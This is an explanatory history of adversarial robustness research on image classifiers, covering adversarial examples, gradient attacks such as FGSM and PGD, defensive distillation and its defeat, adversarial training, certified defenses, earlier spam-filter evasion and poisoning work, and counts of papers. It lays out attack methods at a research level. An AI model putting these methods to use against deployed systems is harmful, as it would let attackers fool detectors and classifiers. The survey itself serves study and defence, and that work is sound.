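# How adversarial robustness became an organized research field after 2013

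## What adversarial examples are, and what makes a research field organized

Adversarial robustness research studies inputs that somebody has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model fail, and models that withstand such inputs. Most of the work is on image classifiers, which name what a picture shows, but similar attacks also work on speech recognition, text, video and malware detection. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples, a term that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Within about a decade the topic had thousands of papers, a US defense research program, common benchmarks and a conference under the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. How quickly the finding became a field depends on which of these developments is used to mark the change.

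### From pixels to scores

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection that much of this research uses, are 32 by 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, which programmers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The model passes the list through a series of layers, multiplying by adjustable weights and adding up, and ends with one score per class, such as airplane, cat or ship. It chooses the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights slightly, many thousands of times, to lower the loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores badly against the others.

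That procedure does not guarantee that two pictures that look the same to a person will get similar scores, though Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they expected it to work that way. They tested this by taking a correctly classified picture, choosing a wrong class, and searching for the smallest change that would make the network choose that class. For every network and every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They made AlexNet, a prominent image network of the time, classify every picture in a varied set as "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while deliberately chosen changes about a sixteenth as large left none.

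Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public ranking of robust models, give the definition in its usual form. Let x be the input, y its correct class, f(x)_c the score for class c, and Δ the set of permitted alterations. An alteration δ succeeds when

argmax_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y, with δ in Δ,

where argmax_c picks out the class with the highest score. Without the set Δ the definition would be empty, because an attacker could swap the picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. The commonest choice is the ℓ∞ rule with a perturbation bound ε, under which no single pixel value may move by more than ε. By custom ε is 8/255 for CIFAR-10, about 3% of the range, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The ℓ2 rule limits the overall length of the alteration instead (the square root of the summed squares), so an attacker may change a few pixels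 a lot or many pixels a little. The core idea has barely moved since: *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input at a very small distance from a real one.

### One step along the gradient

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a way to find such a δ in a single step. It starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, a list of 3,072 numbers, each of which is the rate at which the loss would change if that one pixel value rose slightly. Training already uses the same calculation on the weights, so an attacker who has the model needs no new machinery. The attacker keeps only the plus or minus sign of each number and moves every pixel value by ε in that direction:

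x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J is the loss and θ the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method. It throws away the sizes in the gradient because the ℓ∞ rule caps each pixel separately, so holding one pixel back earns no extra room for another. If the loss were a straight-line function of the pixels, no permitted alteration could do more damage.

A linear score shows where the damage comes from. Suppose the score is w·x: multiply each pixel value by its own weight and add everything up. Changing x by η changes the score by w·η. An attacker who wants the score to fall moves each pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. Every one of the n terms then pushes the same way, and the total shift is ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. With 3,072 inputs, an average magnitude of 0.02 and ε = 8/255, that is

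0.0314 × 0.02 × 3,072 ≈ 1.9,

although no pixel has moved by more than about 3%.

If the score is the log-odds of one class against another (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities), a shift of 1.9 lowers a probability of about 87% to an even chance. The attack therefore changes the label of every picture to which the model gave less than 87%. If the direction for each pixel is instead chosen at random, the pushes mostly cancel. When all the weights have magnitude 0.02, the typical shift is then 0.0314 × 0.02 × √3,072, or about 0.035, some 55 times smaller. This is why classifiers can tolerate noise that makes a picture unrecognizable to a person. Larger pictures can be more vulnerable to the attack, because the number of terms grows while ε stays the same.

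Goodfellow and colleagues argued that although deep networks are not linear, the popular designs come close enough, because their builders make them nearly linear so that they train easily. For a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, where the method is exact, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A bound of 0.25 is large, but the digits stay legible because they are almost pure black and white. On a photograph of a panda, a change bounded by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, made the network GoogLeNet label it "gibbon".

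These results are consistent with the linear explanation but don't prove it, and an attacker can do worse than a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and pulls the picture back inside the permitted set after each one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiments support this conjecture but could not rule out an isolated point with much higher loss that PGD misses.

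### What the attacker may know and do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats a threat model as necessary for the work to be scientific, because without one, either no experiment could refute a proposed defense or a trivial one would. The right threat model depends on the application. Someone defending a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but may not care about harmless programs that get flagged as malicious. Limiting the attacker to small changes also makes little sense there, since the attacker can rewrite as much of the program as they like provided it still does its work.

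The two standard cases for an attacker's knowledge are the white-box attack, in which the attacker has the model and all its weights, and the black-box attack, in which the attacker can at most send inputs and see the model's answers. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, adds a gray-box range between them, which includes attackers who know a network's design but not its weights. Black-box attackers can still fool a model. Some estimate the gradient from the model's answers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Others train a substitute model, find altered pictures that fool it, and use them against the target, which works because different networks tend to fail on the same altered pictures.

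Researchers mostly test in the white-box setting, even though few real attackers have that much access to a model. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. A defense that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse is not always true. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defense with full knowledge of how it works.

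The ℓ∞ threat model is artificial. Carlini and colleagues call it highly limited, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails against tiny bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. They also argue that a successful attack using changes outside a defense's stated threat model is useful research but does not break the defense.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training is the oldest defense still standing. Goodfellow and colleagues gave half the training loss to clean pictures and half to pictures freshly altered against the current state of the model. On altered digits the error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues dropped the mixture and wrote the whole task as a min-max problem:

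min over θ of the average, over pictures x with labels y, of [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Its inner part is the attacker's problem of finding, for a given picture and set of weights, the permitted alteration with the highest loss L. Its outer part is the trainer's problem of choosing weights that make that highest loss as low as possible on average. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD on each against the current weights, computes the loss on the altered versions, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats the process with a new batch. Every update therefore requires several extra gradient computations. The networks also have to be considerably larger than ordinary ones, and, as NIST notes, they usually lose some accuracy on unaltered pictures.

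The 2017 models kept more than 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest white-box attacks in the paper's tests. Against weaker attacks carried over from other models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 64%, which shows how much a reported accuracy depends on the threat model. Training also seems to guarantee less than the min-max formula suggests. If the inner maximum is small for a picture, no permitted alteration can fool the model on it. But PGD finds a bad alteration that isn't necessarily the worst one, so the true maximum may be higher.

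### Upper and lower bounds on robust accuracy

Robust accuracy, the field's main measurement, is strictly the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every permitted alteration. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard, and so in practice infeasible at scale, even for networks with a single layer. Testers therefore attack the model and report the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under the strongest allowed attack they could find.

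In a hypothetical test, a model classifies 8,700 of 10,000 pictures correctly, and an attack finds alterations that fool it on 4,100 of those. These 4,100 failures are certain because the tester has the altered pictures. The other 4,600 pictures survived this attack, but a better one may still defeat some of them, so the true robust accuracy is at most 46%. A stronger attack can only lower that figure, while a weak one, with badly chosen step sizes or too few steps, makes the model look more robust than it is.

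Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal, since the defender has to show that no attack works. Random testing can't show this, because a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure that occurs one time in a billion. Gradient masking can also mislead defenders by making gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. This is why the RobustBench ranking uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and also accepts results from adaptive attacks.

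Certified methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by looking for a proof, for each picture, that no permitted alteration changes the model's answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) distinguishes exact methods, which settle every case but had not then scaled beyond moderately sized networks, from conservative ones, which either find a proof or abstain. When a conservative method abstains, the model may still be robust on that picture. If such a method certifies 3,000 of the 10,000 pictures in the invented case, the true robust accuracy is between 30% and 46%.

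Randomized smoothing, the method that Cohen and colleagues analyzed, takes any classifier, runs it on many copies of a picture with random Gaussian noise of strength σ added, and returns the most common answer. Shifting the picture slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the vote cannot swing far. If the top class wins with probability at least p_A and every other class gets at most p_B, no alteration shorter in ℓ2 length than

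R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. On ImageNet the method certified 49% of pictures at a radius of 0.5, with a model that was right on 67% of unaltered ones, and only 12% at a radius of 3. The guarantee is a proof up to a small chance of sampling error. The radii are modest: at 1.0 an attacker could change one pixel completely or a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

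### Signs of an organized field

By the late 2010s, researchers agreed on what they were studying and how to state a claim about it, and they had a number to argue over. In the introduction to a reading list for newcomers, the security researcher Carlini (2018) called attacks of this kind a "specific sub-field" of adversarial machine learning, which also covers corrupted training data and stolen models. But a topic can have a name and a reading list without much organization. Regular meetings, earmarked money, paid positions and shared measures of progress are better evidence of an organized field.

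In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for the grantmaker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2017) found that people trying to build a young academic field use the same tools, such as workshops, conferences, fellowships, professorships and calls for proposals, and that these often work. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who traced ten technology fields from artificial intelligence to fusion power, call a field self-sustaining when it can expect funding from diverse sources, many groups seek that funding, and the researchers share goals and agree on the main problems. Eight of the ten fields became self-sustaining, in a median of 18 years from the first deliberate work, with a range from 5 to 63. These figures are a rough guide, since Snodin and Kinniment chose the fields and judged the dates themselves.

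Shared measures are on the list for a reason specific to robustness. An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, so figures from two papers are comparable only if both used equally strong attacks under the same threat model. Without common attacks and a common limit on perturbation size, researchers cannot tell whether a newer defense is better.

A count of papers would be far easier to compile, but it misses most of what makes a field organized. A defense that fails within a month of publication adds as much to the total as one that lasts. The total also depends on which papers are included. Carlini keeps a longer list of adversarial example papers that is openly unfiltered, while a count for all of adversarial machine learning includes privacy attacks and data poisoning. The total also doesn't show whether researchers work together. In *Formation of Scientific Fields as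 a Universal Topological Transition*, Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015) looked for the point at which co-authorship connects most of a field's authors into one network. This happened at about 171 authors in quantum computing, 915 in string theory and 6,285 in sustainability science, so a thousand authors could be a formed field in one subject and mostly unconnected researchers in another. Cold fusion was the exception, with links between authors growing only in proportion to the number of authors. *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) found the same transition across fields drawn from more than 189,000 articles.

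Each of the four signs leaves different records. Meetings leave dated programs and calls for papers, which show when a workshop first met and whether it met again. Money leaves solicitations, budgets and award notices, which are good evidence of what a sponsor intended but poor evidence of what resulted. Posts are the hardest to trace, because a university that hires someone to work on adversarial examples may well advertise a job in machine learning or computer security. Shared measures leave software releases and leaderboards, which record exactly when a model was added and what it scored but omit defenses that nobody submitted. These records are also unlikely to begin at the same time, because a few researchers can arrange a workshop in months, while a government program needs planning, solicitation and contracts before anyone starts work.

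## The founding papers and the disagreement over when the field began

Five papers published between 2013 and 2017 established the terms that researchers on adversarial robustness still use. They also led to a disagreement over when the field began. Computer-security researchers had been attacking machine-learning systems since at least 2004, and some of them object to accounts that begin with deep networks.

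### Two groups arrive at the same attack

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, wanted to know how easily a malicious file could get past a detector that had learned from examples. Suppose the detector gives each file x a score g(x), positive if the file looks malicious and negative if it looks harmless. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and tries to

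minimize g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures how much the file has changed. The attack lowers the score in small steps, pulling the file back whenever it strays beyond d_max. A file that only just crossed the line would fool the detector, but a defender could stop it by shifting the threshold slightly, so the attacker keeps going.

Biggio and colleagues tested their attack on PDF files, 500 malicious and 500 harmless. The detectors counted keywords in each file's internal structure. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them, since removing them tends to corrupt the file. A linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, almost always let the malicious file through after 5 to 10 additions. The gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, so the attack kept adding the keyword whose weight most lowered the file's malicious score.

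Small neural networks with a single hidden layer resisted the attack much better at first, but only because the search got stuck far from the boundary, where the networks' score was almost flat and gave it no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulls the file toward regions where harmless files are common, and the attack then worked on many more files. It worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the detector itself and used a substitute trained on 100 files, with labels obtained by querying the target.

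They also altered a handwritten 3 so that a classifier read it as a 7. The changes were easy to see, and with the extra term included, the digit looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper in December of the same year. They wanted to understand what deep networks learn, not to study security. The first of two odd properties they reported was that single units inside a network seem to carry no more meaning than random combinations of units, and the second was adversarial examples. They too searched over inputs with an optimizer, but for the smallest change that would produce an error.

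Szegedy and colleagues also measured how often images altered to fool one network fooled others. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks of different design on one half and a third network on the other, then altered test digits to fool the first network. The second network misclassified 26.2% of these digits and the third 5.9%. When they scaled every change up to a fixed, somewhat larger size, the figures rose to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size caused error rates under 3%. The weakness therefore could not be an accident of one network's training, although the gap between 98% and 43% suggests that the training data mattered a good deal.

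### An explanation and a cheap method

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets of the input space. They thought a test set would almost never contain one, even though nearly every picture has one close by. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that if networks are nearly linear, adversarial examples fill broad regions, and the direction of a change matters much more than the exact point it reaches.

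The linear account also offers an explanation of transfer. Networks that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so a direction that hurts one tends to hurt the others. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits against a deep network and gave them to a shallow softmax classifier, which is linear, and a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds only near stored reference points. When the deep network and the softmax classifier both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and the RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. This fits the linear account better than the pockets account, though Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that linearity doesn't explain every shared mistake.

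The fast gradient sign method probably helped the field as much as the explanation did. Szegedy and colleagues had to run a slow optimization for each picture, which made large experiments on adversarial training impractical. The new method took a single step, so anyone with a trained network could produce adversarial examples in bulk. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training on these examples lowered the error rate on ordinary digits, from 0.94% to 0.84% in their first comparison. That gave machine-learning researchers with no particular interest in attackers a reason to try adversarial training.

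### Defensive distillation and its defeat

Papernot, McDaniel and three co-authors proposed one of the first defenses that seemed to work really well, defensive distillation. It depends on the last step of a classifier, which turns the raw class scores z into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T is a constant called the temperature, normally 1, and a higher value gives less certain probabilities. The defender trains a network at a high temperature such as 100, records its probabilities for the training pictures, and trains a second network of the same size on those probabilities at the same temperature. The defender sets T back to 1 when the second network goes into use. In the original tests, the attack's success rate on handwritten digits fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100.

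In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* that a slightly modified standard attack made the defended network choose the attacker's target class for 96.4% of digits, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) responded in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, a report dated July 19, with experiments in which the defense also resisted the fast gradient sign method. In August, Carlini and Wagner (2016) introduced three new attacks in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change. All three attacks succeeded on every image tested.

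They also worked out why the older attacks had failed. A network that learns at T = 100 has to make its raw scores about 100 times larger to produce the same probabilities. The average size of the scores was 5.8 on the undefended network and 482 on the distilled one. When T is set back to 1, a runner-up that trails the correct class by 5 gets a probability of about 0.7%, but one that trails by 500 gets about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient also rounds to zero, so an attack that follows it has no direction to move in, just as Biggio and colleagues' first attack had stalled on flat neural networks three years earlier.

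Dividing the scores by T again restores the gradient for most attacks. The fast gradient sign method still failed after this repair, and Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why. So Papernot and McDaniel's July result was correct, but it concerned a weak attack, and the defense did not protect against a better one.

The defense did force attackers to make larger changes. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 length of the change needed to reach a randomly chosen wrong class rose from 0.33 to 0.60. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 numbers, however, a change of 0.60 alters each number by less than 3 steps out of 255. Carlini and Wagner released their code and asked anyone proposing a defense to test it against at least these attacks first. Researchers went on to break many more defenses in this way.

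### Training at a larger scale

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues returned to adversarial training, using PGD instead of a single-step attack. Two of their experiments explain why earlier attempts had disappointed. Networks trained on single-step examples with a large ε learned to classify those examples but had no robustness against PGD. Small networks trained on PGD examples assigned the same class to every picture, although the same networks could learn to classify ordinary pictures well.

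Adversarial training lowered the large CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had found the opposite effect on digits. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless concluded that "secure neural networks are within reach", which was optimistic for a model that misclassified more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures under attack. They also published the models and challenged others to break them, which was perhaps more useful than the claim because it let outsiders test the reported accuracy.

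### Spam filters and the security of learning before 2013

People tried to fool email filters that learn from examples long before they tried to fool image classifiers. *"In vivo" spam filtering* (2004) described spammers who padded their messages with common English words and nonsense words so that filters that score each word would rate the messages less likely to be spam. The usual response was to rebuild the filter by hand each time spammers adapted. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) instead treated the problem as a game, computing the spammer's best response to a given filter and then building the filter that did best against that response. In spam experiments, it greatly outperformed a filter trained in the ordinary way.

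Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, objected the following year that this gave the attacker perfect knowledge of the filter, which real spammers rarely have. They studied an attacker who has to reverse-engineer the filter, and they gave each alteration a cost,

a(x) = Σ_i a_i |x_i − x_i^a|,

where x^a is the message the spammer would ideally send and a_i is the price of changing feature i by one unit. If every price is 1, the cost is simply the total amount of change, the same measure that Biggio and colleagues later used for PDF files. By 2005, then, the literature already had an attacker with limited knowledge and a way to price the attacker's changes.

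Other researchers, many of them at the University of California, Berkeley, studied attacks on the learning process itself. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues classified attacks, separating those that tamper with the training data from those that tamper with the inputs to a finished model. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter SpamBayes useless by sending it spam full of ordinary words, which it then learned to treat as suspicious. A more focused version of the attack stopped a victim from receiving particular emails. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov extended such attacks to support vector machines, a more sophisticated kind of classifier.

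By then the subject was called adversarial machine learning. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) used the name as the title of a paper that grew out of an invited talk at the AISec workshop. *Adversarial machine learning* presents a taxonomy of attacks and two models of what an adversary can do, and discusses how much an adversary can know about the algorithm, the features and the training data. It covers most of what researchers now expect a threat model to contain.

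Many researchers in the area also thought that nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion, but the older literature had not tested this properly. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a PDF malware detector. Although they attacked it as hard as they could, only 0.025% of malicious files evaded its nonlinear version. They attributed this to the complicated transformation inside the classifier. But their attack suited linear classifiers, and nobody had yet designed an attack for nonlinear ones. Šrndić and Laskov then worked with Biggio's group on the gradient attack, and later used it to evade nonlinear PDF detectors too.

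### The case against 2014

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) traced the start of adversarial machine learning to the spam papers of 2004 and called the belief that it began in 2014 the "primary misconception" about the field. As evidence that the field was "well-established" by 2014, they cited a 2007 workshop at the machine-learning conference NIPS, a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning*, a 2013 seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, and the AISec workshop, which held its tenth edition in 2017.

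Biggio and Roli also complained that deep-learning researchers kept rediscovering things, such as the use of repeated gradient steps with a projection back into the permitted set. Comparing the procedures largely supports this complaint. Biggio and colleagues' 2013 attack and PGD use the same loop, except that PGD starts from a random point and uses the gradient's sign. The 2013 paper even suggested, in half a sentence, adding the generated attacks to the training set to improve security. Biggio and Roli see an earlier form of training on attacks in Dalvi's work. Mądry and colleagues went much further than the 2013 suggestion, providing evidence that the idea works on large networks and the conditions under which it does.

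*Wild Patterns* also objects that a real attacker has no reason to look for the smallest change that causes an error, and would rather use everything the rules allow to get a confident mistake. Biggio and Roli therefore recommended plotting accuracy against attack strength. Most papers now report robust accuracy at one fixed ε, which is a single point on that curve.

The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found that recent papers on deep networks "seem unaware" of the earlier research. The founding papers' reference lists support this. Neither Szegedy and colleagues nor Goodfellow and colleagues cite any work on the security of machine learning, and Mądry and colleagues cite none from before 2013 in the June 2017 version of their paper. But Papernot and McDaniel used the older term "evasion attacks" in 2016 and noted that other machine-learning techniques had the same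 weakness. Carlini and Wagner, who were at Berkeley like Barreno and Nelson, credited Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing adversarial examples. By 2018, however, Carlini had included Biggio and colleagues' paper among the preliminary readings for newcomers.

Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a survey of twenty years of work, still call the 2014 date a "widespread misconception". Their evidence that it is widespread is thin, because they cite only four works that appear to accept 2014 as the start, and one of them is by Biggio and Roli. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, also from 2026, is better evidence that Szegedy and colleagues still get the credit, since it names them as the first to observe the phenomenon. But that paper is referring to alterations too small for a person to see, and on that definition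 the credit looks right.

### What each side contributed

Biggio and Roli are right about adversarial machine learning as they define it, which includes corrupted training data and evasive spam. They have an interest in the answer, since Biggio led the 2013 evasion paper and Roli co-authored it, but the 2004 and 2005 papers match their description. The term "well-established" is harder to accept, because Huang and colleagues, who belonged to that community and had good reason to promote it, still called it "an emerging field" in 2011.

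Some of the findings of 2013 and 2014 were new, and Biggio and Roli don't claim otherwise. They describe the two gradient attacks of 2013 as parallel discoveries from different premises. When a spammer changes the words of an email, the change is visible, and nobody was surprised that a filter could miss the email. A photograph that looks unchanged but is classified as an ostrich is much stranger, because it casts doubt on what the network has learned even where no attacker exists. Szegedy and colleagues showed this in the best image networks of the day, which many other researchers were building on. Biggio and colleagues had already used substitute models to attack a detector, but with the same learning algorithm and similar data. In December 2013, Szegedy and colleagues newly showed that images altered to fool one network can also fool a network of a different design, or one trained on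 a separate half of the data.

Distribution may also have mattered. Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper to a preprint server immediately, while the evasion paper appeared there only in August 2017, four years after its publication. Machine-learning researchers who followed the field through preprints could easily have missed it.

The older community contributed a way to describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, which it had worked out years before papers on deep networks did so consistently. It also had experienced researchers such as Nelson, who co-wrote the 2006, 2008 and 2011 Berkeley papers and finished a Berkeley dissertation on learning in adversarial environments in 2010. He was in Potsdam by the time of the 2013 evasion paper, which joined researchers from Cagliari, Potsdam and Tübingen. The community's workshop, AISec, was already running when deep-learning researchers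 took up the topic.

It is harder to show that the later field grew out of this earlier work. The founding deep-learning papers did not use it, and researchers discovered several ideas twice, which suggests two communities that merged slowly after about 2016. Tekeste and colleagues object to the 2014 date, but they also say that the subject gained recognition across computing from that year.

### How much the date matters for speed

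How quickly the field appears to have organized depends heavily on which start date is used. DARPA's 2019 announcement of its GARD program, a rough marker of organization, came 15 years after the spam papers and a little over 5 years after Szegedy and colleagues' paper. In Snodin and Kinniment's sample, fields became self-sustaining after a median of 18 years, and the fastest took 5. Adversarial machine learning therefore looks fairly ordinary if counted from the early date, while adversarial robustness is close to the fastest in the sample if counted from the late one. One government program is a weaker test than theirs, so the comparison makes the field look faster than it should on either date.

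The later date is better for adversarial robustness in the narrow sense. Before December 2013, nobody was trying to make deep image networks withstand invisible changes to images, because nobody had reported that such changes made them fail. But the field wasn't built from nothing in that short interval, since researchers could draw on nine years of work on attackers, even if many of them didn't know about it.

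Some accounts date the field to 2013 and others to 2014, mostly because Szegedy and colleagues posted their paper in the last weeks of 2013 and presented it at a conference in 2014. Citations of the paper use both years.

Mixing the two founding dates is worse than choosing either one. A history that dates the field from 2013 but counts the AISec workshop among its achievements is inconsistent, because the workshop was already running regularly by then. A consistent history can either date the field from 2004 and include AISec, or date it from 2013 and treat AISec as inherited from the older subject. The choice of date doesn't affect yearly growth after 2014, since the ratio of papers in 2018 to papers in 2017, for example, is the same either way.

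## Growth measured by counting papers

The dispute over when the field began has little effect on counts of papers published after 2014, but those counts still differ by a factor of two or more. Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples had 13,697 entries when it stopped in September 2025. Figures from the Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks research output, imply about 33,000 English-language articles on adversarial machine learning for 2019 to 2024 alone. Both could be right, because they cover different collections and use different criteria for inclusion.

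### Carlini's list and its continuation

The earliest count is in a footnote in *Wild Patterns*. In 2017 Biggio and Roli wrote that more than 150 papers on the subject had appeared in the previous two years, or six or seven a month, on arXiv, where machine-learning researchers commonly post papers before publication. They didn't explain how they counted, and the footnote is attached to a sentence about countermeasures, so the figure may leave out papers that only proposed attacks.

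Carlini kept his list of papers by hand. In November 2019, his reading list for newcomers linked to it, describing it as a list of "1000+" papers. *New pages*, an announcement from a research group at Waseda University in Japan, gives the list's final total as 13,697 and introduces a continuation that the group updates weekly.

The continuation uses a text classifier in place of a human reader. The classifier turns each paper's text into a list of word weights, giving more weight to words that are common in that paper and rare elsewhere. A simple model trained on Carlini's entries combines these weights into a score between 0 and 100%, and every new paper that scores at least 40% goes on the list. The group reports an AUC of 0.998 on entries held back from training, which means that a randomly chosen paper that belongs on the list outscored a randomly chosen paper that doesn't 99.8% of the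 time.

A filter can classify most arXiv papers correctly and still inflate the count, because most papers are easy to reject and the topic is rare. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether language models can break published defenses, started from 612,495 arXiv papers from the previous ten years. A simple classifier reduced them to just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, about 1 in 60. If a filter wrongly accepted only 0.5% of the other 602,000, it would add about 3,000 irrelevant papers to the 10,000.

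By September 1, 2026, Waseda University's list had 2,806 papers posted since September 15, 2025, including 226 from August. Only 40 of the August papers score 90% or more, and almost 100 score below 60%. The lowest-scoring papers include a game-theory paper about dividing defensive resources across a network and a method for training image generators. Many of the higher-scoring papers concern corrupted training data rather than adversarial examples. The total therefore includes some papers that Carlini would probably have left out.

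### Doubling time and the recent monthly rate

Carlini's list grew about 13.7-fold in the 5.8 years between November 2019 and September 2025. If it grew at a steady percentage rate, its doubling time was

5.8 × ln 2 / ln 13.7 ≈ 1.5 years.

The starting figure is rough, since "1000+" could mean anything above 1,000. If the list already had 1,500 entries, the doubling time was about 1.8 years.

Steady doubling doesn't fit the other counts, though. Doubling from a start of 1,000 papers would mean about 600 new ones in 2020 and more than 500 a month by September 2025. *Machine learning adversarial attacks are a ticking time bomb*, an article on the data-science website KDnuggets, counts about 1,100 arXiv abstracts from 2020 that mention "adversarial attacks" or "adversarial examples". Waseda's list has grown by only about 240 papers a month. Growth was therefore faster than the average early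 in the period and slower later. A starting figure of 1,500 leads to the same conclusion.

| Period | Source | New papers per month | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2016 to 2017 | *Wild Patterns* | At least 6 | Not stated |
| 2020 | KDnuggets | About 90 | Phrases in abstracts |
| November 2019 to September 2025 | Carlini | About 180 on average | List kept by hand |
| September 2025 to August 2026 | Waseda University | About 240 | Text classifier |

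The counting methods differ, so the table gives only a rough history. The monthly rate doubled about once a year between the first two rows and took about four years to double between 2020 and 2026. The first estimate is less certain because it rests on a footnote that gives only a minimum.

The monthly counts from Waseda show no growth over the past year. From mid-September 2025 to the end of February 2026 the list gained 1,235 papers, or about 225 a month. It then gained 248 in March, 241 in April, 341 in May and 295 in June, before returning to about the earlier rate with 220 in July and 226 in August. The May peak probably reflects the deadline for NeurIPS, the conference formerly called NIPS, which usually falls in that month.

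The record covers only one year, and a classifier replaced the human reader just before it began, so part of the apparent slowdown could come from the change in method. But for the true rate to be 500 a month, the classifier would have to miss more than half of the relevant papers, which is unlikely given its loose 40% cut-off. The number of new papers per month has most likely levelled off, well above the 2020 rate. At 240 a month, the combined total of about 16,500 would take more than five and a half years to double.

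### Papers that searches miss and figures that go stale

The search reported by KDnuggets found no papers from 2014, which is an error. Goodfellow and colleagues posted *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* in December of that year, and its abstract begins by observing that several kinds of model "consistently misclassify adversarial examples". Missing one paper hardly affects the total for 2020, but it matters a lot in a chart that starts from zero, which gives the impression that there was no earlier work on the topic.

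Searching for fixed phrases also favors deep-learning researchers over security researchers. Biggio and colleagues used the term "evasion attacks" in 2013, and earlier papers on spam used other terms. A search for "adversarial examples" will find most of the deep-learning papers but few of the older security papers, so the results seem to support the later start date, though they mostly reflect word choice.

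Outdated figures also keep being repeated. In August 2023, *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* still described Carlini's list as having "1000+ articles", a figure taken from a page that Carlini last updated in 2019. By August 2023, the list would have had about 5,000 entries if it had grown at a steady percentage rate since 2019, or about 9,000 if it had grown by a constant number each month. Comparing the two sources would wrongly suggest no growth in those four years.

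The total also depends on how strictly the papers are checked. After reducing its collection to just over 10,000 papers, *AutoAdvExBench* used the language model GPT-4o to pick out 1,652 that might propose defenses. A manual check then left 211 that were certainly defenses, had code available and differed enough from one another to be worth including. This figure leaves out many real defenses, but it gives some idea of how much of a large total consists of papers that other researchers can't easily test or that repeat an earlier idea.

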